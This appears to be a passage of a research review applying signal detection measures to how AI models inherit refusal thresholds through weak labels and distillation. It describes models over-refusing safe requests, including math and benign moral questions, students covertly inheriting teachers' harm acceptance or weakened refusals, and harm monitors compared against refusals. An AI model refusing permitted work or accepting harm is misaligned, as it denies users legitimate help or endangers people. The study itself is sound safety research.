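| Source of the reward | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Approximate d′ | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 40% | 4% | 1.5 | +1.0 |
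| Majority vote of the untrained student's own answers | 58% | 10% | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Judge that accepts as many answers as the key | 67% | 17% | 1.4 | +0.3 |

The estimates ignore the 1–2% of answers that changed between right and wrong, but the students still differ much more in threshold than in discrimination. This agrees with a separate test by Yue and Vance. They had the untrained model answer each question 32 times and withheld the answers on which it was least consistent. Students trained with the answer key did no better than this rule.

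A single threshold does not explain the most striking result, however. The judges were doubtful about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. At the strictest setting, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about these capitals. Llama then refused to answer 98% of unseen questions about former-state capitals it had known before training. It had learned to withhold these answers but still knew most of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

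To check whether the 12 verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections and changed only those 12. Llama refused 5% of questions about the capitals of former states when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Errors without a pattern had no such effect. One artificial grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers. Once its students were trained, it rewarded 83–85% of their wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is no more than chance.

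The students also exaggerated their judges' tendency to reject correct answers about former states. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, while its student refused 89% and 5%, respectively. Because "I don't know" earns half a point, the student scores best by answering any kind of question on which the judge accepts more than half of its answers, and refusing the rest. The same majority rule makes a student more cautious than its labeler when errors are random, but here it applies to each category separately. Combining judges did not help, because they shared this tendency. A majority vote of five judges still removed 85% of the known former-state capitals in one student and 95% in the other.

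These judges were about the same size as the students or somewhat larger, so the experiment can't show whether a much stronger student would resist. It suggests that safety researchers should measure thresholds separately for each topic. For example, a labeler that is strict only about chemistry could produce a student that refuses most chemistry questions but has a normal overall refusal rate. Loosening the student's threshold across all topics to correct this would make it too permissive about everything else.

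## Distillation experiments that change a teacher's caution on purpose

The judges in Yue and Vance's experiments differed in both what they knew and how strict they were. A cleaner method is to take one model, change how readily it acts or refuses, and train students from the altered copies. Several studies from 2026 do this through distillation, in which a student learns from another model's outputs or output probabilities. The teachers in these studies are all at least as strong as their students, so they are not weak labelers. But two of the studies report enough to separate the threshold for acting or refusing from the ability to tell safe from unsafe.

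### A scale of evidence computed by rule

Dong and colleagues test whether a model knows when an action is warranted. Each question in their test, FlipAct, describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. Suppose a very dry room is two steps below normal moisture. A humidifier that adds two steps brings it back to normal, which gives an evidence score of +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps leaves the room five steps from normal instead of two, for a score of −3. If v is the distance from normal and m is the tool's effect,

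evidence score = |v| − |v + m|

and the right answer is yes when the score is above zero. Language models supplied the properties of the tools, but the rule computes every answer. The same two tools also appear in a dangerously wet room, where the answers are reversed, so a model can't succeed just by knowing what a humidifier does.

The researchers then fit a curve to how often a model says yes at each score:

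P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(score − τ)))

The slope, a, measures discrimination, which they call sensitivity. The criterion, τ, is the score at which the curve crosses one half. Acting is the positive response here, which reverses the sign convention for refusals, so a positive τ or c means the model is reluctant to act.

Across 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 0.58 in the 32-billion version. Size did not reliably predict the criterion. Two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10. Most models were reluctant to act, including 18 of the 21 whose criterion could be estimated well. Within some families τ moved toward zero as models grew, but this was partly a result of better discrimination, because τ follows c/d′.

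Dong and colleagues rely on the sign of τ and on how models rank by it, rather than on its exact values, because models responded to whether the score was positive or negative and hardly at all to its size. Nine of those 21 models also never said yes to half of the questions at any score, so their τ marks where the fitted curve crosses one half, which their actual answers never did.

### Distilling a shifted criterion

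Dong and colleagues made each teacher in the distillation experiment by applying activation steering to a copy of its student. They calculated the difference between the model's average internal activations on questions it answered yes and questions it answered no, then added a multiple of that difference to its internal activations as it ran. They chose the multiple that moved τ furthest while keeping a and d′ close to their original values. The unsteered student trained on 940 questions to match the teacher's next-word probabilities and never saw the correct answers.

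In a separate experiment, the same four models trained on the correct answers. The table gives results on questions held out from training.

| Student | a before | a after distillation | a after correct labels | τ before | τ after distillation | τ after correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
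| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Distillation made all four students more ready to act. The shift was more than twice its standard error for three students and just under twice for Gemma. None of the changes in sensitivity was significant, although the estimates for Qwen3-8B and Mistral are too imprecise to rule out a modest change. Steering a teacher by the same amount in a random direction moved its student's τ at most a fifth as far.

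Pairs of questions about the same tool help explain how a student can learn a teacher's caution without its ability to tell safe from unsafe, or the reverse. In each pair, the tool would help in one situation and do damage in the other, and how strongly the model favors yes over no is measured in both. The difference between the two numbers reflects how well the model tells the situations apart, and their sum reflects how readily it says yes, which is its criterion. The steered teachers differed from their students mainly in the sum, and the students reproduced between 88% and 104% of that change, so they inherited the criterion almost completely.

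Correct labels raised sensitivity by 0.48 to 1.19 and accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points. They also moved τ close to zero, as the theory of noisy labels predicts for labels that lean in neither direction. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over reliably to other tests.

The shifted criterion carried over to other benchmarks. Dong and colleagues tested the distilled students on six, which covered tool calls, missing information and planning. In all 23 combinations of student and benchmark that they could score, c moved toward acting. AUC stayed within 0.02 of its starting value on the five benchmarks where they could calculate it. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a student had been too reluctant to act, but it usually fell where a student already acted too readily, in one case by almost ten points. The direction of the shift therefore has to suit the task, and fifty labeled examples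 were usually enough to determine the right direction.

In one of these results, unequal spread made d′ misleading. On QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve it, Qwen3-8B's d′ rose by 0.72 after distillation while its AUC fell slightly. Someone looking only at d′ would have concluded that the teacher had improved its student's judgment.

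### How much was a preference for "yes"

Most of the shift on FlipAct's own questions came from a preference for answering "yes". Dong and colleagues measured this preference with reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means act. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's rate of choosing to act rose 30 percentage points on the original questions but fell 11 points on the reversed ones. Averaging the two changes gives a rise of about 9 points in readiness to act, and a preference for "yes" accounts for the other 20 or so. The average rise was also about 9 points for Mistral, but only 2 for Qwen3.5-9B and zero for Gemma.

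As a further check, Qwen3-8B and Gemma were also trained on a teacher that simply favored "yes". On the two benchmarks without a yes-or-no answer, these students moved less toward acting than the students of the steered teachers did, so the steered teachers had passed on more than a preference for the word "yes". But the shifts on these benchmarks were small. On When2Call, where a model picks one of four replies, c fell by only about 0.05. For Qwen3-8B, the teacher that favored "yes" alone produced half to three quarters of the steered teachers' shift.

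Safety labels are often a single word, so a student trained on a cautious labeler's verdicts could learn to favor the word "unsafe" and still answer users' requests much as before. The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that a preference for a word can also spread to freely written replies, at least in some models. Researchers would need to test a student both as a classifier and as an assistant to find out which had happened.

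### Teachers that accept or avoid harm

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) is closer to safety than FlipAct, which concerns humidifiers and ice packs rather than dangerous requests. Tang and Yen trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, one to accept harm for the sake of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both copies then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. They kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained three smaller models (Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B) on the correct answers. The smaller models' training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

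They measured the effect with ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between two plans. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios with people at risk in which the model rejects the harmful plan. Control pragmatism is the share of similar scenarios with only property at risk in which the model goes ahead with the risky plan.

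These two figures are enough to calculate d′ and c. If rejecting the risky plan is the positive response, harm avoidance is the hit rate, and one minus control pragmatism is the false alarm rate. The harm-accepting teacher has a hit rate of 0.249 and a false alarm rate of 0.022, so

d′ = z(0.249) − z(0.022) = −0.68 + 2.02 = 1.34

c = −½ (−0.68 − 2.02) = 1.35

With this choice of positive response, a lower c again means more caution.

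| Model | Harm avoidance | Control pragmatism | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting teacher (Qwen3-32B) | 24.9% | 97.8% | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Harm-avoiding teacher (Qwen3-32B) | 56.3% | 87.0% | 1.29 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 95.3% | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-avoiding teacher | 58.7% | 85.4% | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| Ministral-8B, harm-accepting teacher | 18.9% | 96.7% | 0.95 | 1.36 |
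| Ministral-8B, harm-avoiding teacher | 34.2% | 92.7% | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1% | 92.7% | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-avoiding teacher | 51.5% | 81.7% | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The teachers differ by 0.87 in the threshold c and hardly at all in d′. Their students show the same pattern, with a smaller difference in c. The gap in harm avoidance is 27.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite, and almost all of it comes from the threshold. Tang and Yen repeated the training of these two students with different random seeds. Over three runs, the difference in c averaged about 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for Granite, roughly two thirds of the difference between the teachers. The conversion is approximate, partly because ManagerBench counts an unreadable answer as a failure on either measure, which lowers d′.

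Learning from any of these teachers made Granite more cautious, so the effect of a teacher's own threshold is visible only when students are compared with each other, not with Granite before distillation. Granite's c was 1.16 before distillation and fell to 1.02 with the harm-accepting teacher and to 0.61 with the unaltered Qwen3-32B.

Inheritance was also weaker when the teachers were altered copies of Mistral-Small. These teachers differed by 0.66 in c, while their students differed by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.33 for Ministral and only 0.04 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the reason.

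The students showed no consistent ordering on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests. Their teachers barely differed on these tests either. The harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%, so the students had almost no difference in refusals to inherit. The experiment therefore can't show whether a refusal threshold passes through ordinary answers. It does show that caution about one kind of decision can change without changing refusals, which is a reason to measure each separately.

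### How ordinary answers carry a threshold

The signal in the teachers' answers was hard to see. At about 2% of positions in the text, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, usually ordinary ones such as "how" or "hold". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training loss, the gap in harm avoidance shrank by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with leaving out the same number of random positions. The gap remained when another model paraphrased the answers. A gap also appeared when the students wrote all the training answers themselves and the teachers only scored them.

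Later safety training made the students more cautious but did not erase the difference between those with harm-accepting teachers and those with unaltered ones. Tang and Yen trained students on pairs of answers in which the safer one was preferred. For Granite, c fell from 1.02 to 0.14 in the student of the harm-accepting teacher and from 0.61 to −0.05 in the student of the unaltered teacher, which roughly halved the gap between them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.37.

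These findings belong to wider research on subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) credits the first demonstration to Cloud and colleagues in 2025. A teacher with some trait, such as a love of cats, continues sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers picks up the trait. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) classes it as a form of "covert influence", in which human readers and language model judges find little trace of the bias in the data.

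Teachers with a stronger trait tend to produce students with a stronger trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measured this with 102 small teachers that preferred dogs. The strength of the teacher's preference explained 73.8% of the variance in how the students ranked. If caution behaves the same way, the labeler's own threshold is an easy first estimate of the caution its student will inherit.

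König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured refusals directly in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They made teachers by weakening refusal to five different degrees in two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-2. Each student started from the same model as its teacher and trained only on answers to harmless prompts. The transfer ratio is the change in how often the student complies with harmful requests, divided by the same change in the teacher. For Qwen2.5, the ratio rose from 0.32 to 0.61 as the teachers became less safe, excluding the mildest change, which was too small to measure. Llama-2 students hardly changed until their teachers complied with nearly every harmful request, at which point the ratio was 0.25 to 0.32.

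The change in Llama-2 may look sudden partly because it is measured in percentages. When a student complies with only 2% of harmful requests, its cut-off is far out on the tail of the bell curve, where moving it moderately changes the rate very little. Converting the rates to z-scores changes the last three Llama-2 ratios from 0.07, 0.25 and 0.32 to roughly 0.19, 0.36 and 0.38, which looks more gradual. These figures are rough because the test had only 100 prompts. Because all the prompts were harmful, the results also can't show whether the students' thresholds rose or their discrimination fell.

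Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a contrary finding that the effect occurs at every size of this added set once the other training settings are adjusted. Dong and colleagues, Tang and Yen, and König and colleagues all used LoRA or a variant of it, so none of them shows how much caution a student would inherit if training updated all of its weights.

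### A teacher that refused everything

A student trained to imitate a teacher doesn't always adopt the teacher's threshold for refusing. In Li and colleagues' SafeSteer, the student did not copy its teacher's blanket refusals. The method uses only harmful prompts and limits the training loss to the 50 tokens (words or parts of words) most closely tied to refusing. On seven safety tests, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered unsafely fell from 4.6% to 1.5%. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 96.0% to 94.0%.

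The teacher's answers contained no information about which requests are harmful, so the student must have drawn that distinction itself. This is encouraging for the use of weak labelers, because it suggests that a capable student can learn when to refuse from examples that don't explain it. But ordinary instructions are easy to recognize as safe, so a student with a somewhat lower threshold for refusing could still answer them while wrongly refusing safe requests that sound alarming.

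Other students have become much less willing to answer safe questions. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a student distilled from a reasoning model refused 32% of benign moral questions, compared with 0.52% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The paper attributes this to the student poorly distinguishing benign questions from adversarial ones, but a lower threshold for refusing would also raise the refusal rate.

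### A theory in which both are inherited

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offer a mathematical model with separate terms for discrimination and caution. They use log odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), where signal detection theory uses z-scores. In terms of hits and false refusals, their two quantities are

discrimination, K = logit(hit rate) − logit(false refusal rate)

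tendency to refuse = logit(hit rate) + logit(false refusal rate)

These play the same roles as d′ and −2c. When Du and colleagues applied the first formula to published data from one model at several refusal thresholds, K stayed near 3.47 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so discrimination was about the same at each threshold.

The model then predicts that a student inherits both the teacher's caution and its ability to tell safe from unsafe. When imitation is as strong as possible, the student's K and tendency to refuse each increase by the teacher's value. For example, the cautious labeler with d′ = 1.5 has K = 2.5 and a tendency to refuse of 1.7, while a neutral student with d′ = 3 starts with K = 5.3 and no tendency either way. After training, the student refuses 99.2% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones, down from 6.7%.

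The theory of noisy labels predicts that a student of the same labeler will refuse 15% to 31% of safe requests. The two theories differ because Du and colleagues in effect treat the labeler's verdict as a second opinion that the student adds to its own. Under that assumption, any teacher better than chance improves its student's discrimination. Training on labels usually rewards the student for matching the verdict instead. Du and colleagues checked only the relation between hits and false refusals against data, not the equations for inheritance, so their optimistic prediction remains untested.

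### What carries over to weak labelers

Imitation alone can pass a threshold from one model to another with little change in the ability to tell safe from unsafe, which is the most useful result here for understanding weak labelers. It fits Li and Cai's prediction that a constant bias is among the easiest errors for a student to inherit. It also makes it unlikely that the inherited caution in earlier experiments was always really confusion about what is safe.

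The experiments are much weaker evidence that discrimination is not inherited. In FlipAct the teacher and the student started with the same discrimination, and the two Qwen teachers in Tang and Yen's study had nearly the same d′, so no student learned from a teacher with distinctly worse discrimination. Weak labelers give many wrong answers, and *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) suggests that students would copy them. It found that distillation passes on a teacher's wrong answers disproportionately, and more so when training relies more heavily on the teacher.

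FlipAct's teachers were also unusually easy to imitate. Each teacher had the same weights as its student except for a single added direction, and the student saw the teacher's exact probabilities. A weak labeler usually represents harmfulness differently from its student and often supplies only yes-or-no verdicts. A student that learns to give the majority verdict can exaggerate the labeler's lean, which matching probabilities avoids. Tang and Yen's results show that a shared starting model is not essential, but their students were a quarter the size of the Qwen teachers. It is unknown whether a student larger than its teacher would resist inheriting the teacher's level of caution. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeat fewer of a weak labeler's mistakes, but did not report which kinds of mistakes.

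These studies also cannot show whether a stronger student would keep its teacher's cut point, c or β, because these versions of a threshold differ only when the teacher and student differ in discrimination. FlipAct could be adapted to test this by using Qwen3-8B and its steered copy as teachers for Qwen3-32B, which has a slope of 0.58 on the full test compared with 0.44 for Qwen3-8B. Suppose the two teachers' criteria were 4.4 apart on the evidence scale, which is how far distillation moved Qwen3-8B's criterion. If training did not change Qwen3-32B's slope, the criteria of its two trained copies would be 4.4 apart if they kept the teachers' cut points, about 3.4 apart if they kept c, and about 2.6 apart if they kept β. The standard error of the original shift was 0.7, so the test would need more questions or more training runs to tell neighboring predictions apart.

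## Measurements of released models, from their answers and their internal states

The teachers in the distillation experiments were copies that researchers had altered. Released models also differ in threshold and discrimination. In FlipAct's survey of 44 open models, size predicted discrimination much better than it predicted the threshold. Other studies from 2026 measure both properties in models' refusals and related judgments, and some look for them in internal activations.

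### How far a system prompt moves the threshold

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 released models with different system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Each kind came in three levels of clarity: vague ("Be safety-first when responding"), explicit about when the rule applies, and explicit with a fallback for uncertain cases. They worded each version three ways, making 72 prompts. Ten open models answered the same 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe, under every prompt.

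Average c was 0.55 when the prompt favored direct answers and 0.30 when it favored refusals, and it was lower in the second case for all 13 models. Average d′ stayed between about 2.25 and 2.46. Clearer prompts also made the models more cautious, with c falling from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, but had no reliable effect on d′. For a model with d′ = 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

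These shifts are small compared with the differences between models. The published test statistics imply that the choice of model accounts for about 91% of the variance in both c and d′, while the kind of prompt accounts for only 2% in c and less than 1% in d′. A model's caution therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, much like its ability to tell safe from unsafe, and a system prompt adjusts it only moderately.

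The figures for the three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are much less certain because their samples were small. Only 8 of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered were unsafe. Gemini's d′ of 4.08 was the highest in the study, but it isn't comparable with Gemma-4-31B's 3.02 on the full set. The main result held on the 28 shared requests, where prompts again affected c more than d′.

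A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the refusals. It agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105 answers from the frontier models. Most of the disagreements were over answers that the rater called safe help, and the judge correctly labeled 18 of the 21 that the rater called refusals, so the problem is less serious for c and d′ than the overall agreement suggests. The scoring rule may matter more, because it counts safe help and clarifying questions as non-refusals. When a model steers an unsafe request toward something harmless, the answer is scored as a miss, which raises c and probably contributes to the positive averages.

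### Predicted refusals and sampling temperature

A model can have different thresholds for describing its own behavior and for acting. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in three wordings, and then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. Here the signal is an actual refusal and the positive response is a predicted refusal, so a negative c means that a model predicts refusals too readily.

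| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |

Llama discriminated much better than GPT-5.2 but predicted its own behavior less accurately. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, its predictions would have been right about 95% of the time. Its c of −0.86 means that its stated threshold is lower than the one it applies. This does not mean that Llama is overcautious with users, because c was measured against Llama's own behavior, not against whether the requests were unsafe.

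For Claude Sonnet 4, too, most mistakes were predicted refusals that did not happen. Across the models, mistakes were most common on requests that Gondil had graded "likely harmful". If a developer labels requests by asking a language model "Would you refuse this?", the labels could be a good deal stricter than how the model actually responds, and a student would learn from those stricter labels.

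Gondil also reports that almost no request drew refusals 40% to 60% of the time, and takes this as a sign that models switch sharply from answering to refusing. But each request had three wordings, so its refusal rate could normally be only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, all of which fall outside that range.

In Cacioli's experiment, a higher sampling temperature raised both AUC and c, but the models' answers got worse. The base version of Llama 3 was right 59% of the time at the lowest temperature and 34% at the highest. According to Cacioli, this happens because temperature changes which answer the model writes, and high temperatures spread out the log-probabilities, which makes right and wrong answers easier to separate. In a test of refusals, temperature could likewise change both the content of the replies and the model's readiness to refuse.

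### What a model represents and what its answers use

A third way to move a threshold is to tell the model how common each kind of case is. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tried this with six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. The task doesn't involve safety, but the right answers are known, and Laubrock could compare the models' answers with their internal activations.

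One version of the prompt said that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and the other said 80%. Switching between them changed the threshold c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. In a third of the comparisons, c did not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed c by 0.78. A measured threshold therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

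The base rate is the first factor in the formula for β from the first section. An ideal judge that learned the base rate had changed from 20% to 80% would raise its log odds for every text by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models' log odds rose by only 6% to 51% of that amount, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The shift also depended on wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, stating the human share first cut it from 10.65 to 5.61. If safety judgments behave the same way, a developer who tells a model that unsafe requests are rare can expect its threshold to move in the right direction, but not by the right amount.

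To measure what the models represented, Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes distinguished human from AI texts with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance. Some models' answers had a negative d′, which means that the preference for the answer "AI" was stronger for human texts than for AI texts, and no choice of threshold can cause that. On average, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34.

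For negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training often had the opposite effect. In the base version of Apertus 1.5, probes separated every true statement from every false one, but the model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, d′ rose to 4.54, the highest value the test could register. Fine-tuning had changed the readout, which is how the model turns what it represents into an answer.

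Laubrock located the change by copying internal states from one version of a model into the other. From about the middle layers onward, the states at the words after the text, where the model forms its answer, carried the difference. In some models, though, the earlier layers also represented the text itself differently.

A student model whose refusals separate safe from unsafe requests poorly may still represent the difference well internally. Training on the labeler's labels may have led it to base its refusals on the wrong features. This possibility complicates the idea that a student inherits its labeler's ability to tell safe from unsafe.

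A training experiment supports this possibility. Laubrock fine-tuned the base model OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 additional judgments of news texts. The labels on these judgments were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. The table gives the d′ of the resulting answers.

| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
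|---|---|---|---|---|
| News like that in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on chats. Probes could still separate the chats almost as well as before, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42 in the base model. The answers got worse because features typical of AI-written news predict the wrong label in chats. After training on correct labels, the model's answers to individual chats correlated with the scores of a probe trained on news (a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after random labels). About 2,000 labels were enough to determine which features the model used, and accurate labels for one kind of text made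 its answers worse on another. A strong student trained only on blatantly dangerous requests might likewise misjudge subtle ones.

Across runs with random labels that differed only in their random seed, the threshold c ranged from −1.10 to +2.33. When labels carry no information about the right answer, a model's threshold can depend largely on chance during training.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

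For safety, the parallel question is whether a model that refuses a safe request has mistaken it for a harmful one. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the end of the request, the states for harmless requests that the model refused resembled those for harmless requests that it answered, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. The model seems to have represented these requests as harmless and refused them anyway.

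Zhao and colleagues also computed two directions in the activations, one running from harmless to harmful requests and the other from answered to refused ones. In Llama 2 the two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations can make a model refuse a harmless request. When the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not.

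That last result is weaker than it looks, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. If the refusal direction only makes negative words more likely, the answer would stay "No" however the model judged the request. When a reader raised this problem, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may simply elicit refusal words. The comparison of internal states at two points does not have this problem.

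A low threshold could still explain many of these false refusals. A model with a very low threshold could refuse even requests that resemble harmless ones more than harmful ones. If so, the harmless requests it refuses should lie nearer the harmful side than those it answers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports this pattern. After an intervention that made models refuse more, the harmless prompts they newly refused were closer to a classifier's decision boundary than those they still answered. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing a model further along any of several refusal directions raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together, much as lowering the threshold would.

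Other results don't fit a single threshold on a single scale. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the direction associated with false refusals differs from the one associated with refusing harmful requests and varies from layer to layer. False refusals also take more dimensions to describe, which suggests they have several causes.

The link between judging a request harmful and refusing it also varies by topic. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) isolated the part of a model's harm representation specific to each of 11 categories, then added it to the activations for harmless instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of them. The signal for illegal activity raised harm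 judgments by 5.1 points, and the model refused 7.1% of the instructions.

Categories that raised harm judgments more also tended to cause more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each model. But the chance of refusal at a given level of apparent harm varies by category, so even one model can have several thresholds. Yue and Vance's students showed a similar pattern, withholding answers about former states but not about present-day ones.

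*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suggests that much of what informs a model's judgments has little influence on whether it refuses. As the researchers transferred more components of the internal difference between paired prompts, the effect on the model's judgments kept growing, from 0.05 with one component to 0.66 with sixteen, while the effect on refusals leveled off at about a quarter.

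Zhao and colleagues propose a safeguard that uses a model's internal readings of harm in place of its refusals, and report that it is especially good at recognizing harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tests whether such readings are more accurate than refusals. It sets the cut-off on an internal reading so that it flags as many benign prompts as the model itself refuses, then compares how many harmful prompts each one catches. At this matched false alarm rate, the internal readings had no advantage. This suggests that they are not far more accurate than refusals, so using them in place of refusals may not fix false refusals.

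### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes overrefusal to the way safety training pairs whole requests with refusals. For example, one harmful training request is for help with a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse it may also come to associate refusal with making a video and with the words "Can you help me", though both are harmless. The paper calls such harmless cues refusal triggers. If this explanation is right, overrefusal is partly a failure to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, because the model reacts to features that both share.

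To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it "legally and securely". Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training that gave 20% of the weight to refusing harmful requests and 80% to answering ordinary ones, it refused 71%. When GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned requests to be less like the originals, the model refused 45%. This fits the trigger explanation, although the rewritten requests were also vaguer and may simply have sounded less suspicious.

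Xue and colleagues also found that benign requests the model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal states than those it answered. This is weaker evidence because they measured similarity at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that internal states reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The model refuses most of the triggers too, so any refused request would probably resemble them at that token, whatever its wording.

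A comparison of training sets is more informative. Along with the harmful requests, one version of the model trained on about 22,000 general instructions and another on only 248 benign requests built from the triggers. The first refused 98.6% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and the second 92.1%. Combining these hit rates with the refusals of four kinds of safe request gives d′ and c for each:

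| Safe requests | Refused, general data | Refused, trigger data | d′, general → trigger | c, general → trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 57.2% | 21.1% | 2.0 → 2.2 | −1.2 → −0.3 |
| Alarming-sounding requests | 99.9% | 59.2% | −0.8 → 1.2 | −2.6 → −0.8 |
| Math word problems | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0.5 → 3.7 | −2.0 → +0.5 |
| SQL database tasks | 99.1% | 5.4% | −0.2 → 3.0 | −2.3 → +0.1 |

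For ordinary conversation, the trigger data barely changed d′ and mainly raised a refusal threshold that was far too low. For math problems and database tasks, the change in d′ was very large. A model trained with general data refused school math about as readily as harmful requests, so no single threshold could have separated the two. The experiment therefore shows both a misplaced threshold and a poor ability to tell safe from unsafe, and which one dominates depends on the kind of safe request.

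The results also depended on how similar the benign data was to the harmful training requests. When Xue and colleagues built the benign data from the loosest rewrites of the triggers, refusals of ordinary conversation rose from 21% to 60%, and the corresponding d′ fell from 2.2 to about 1.5.

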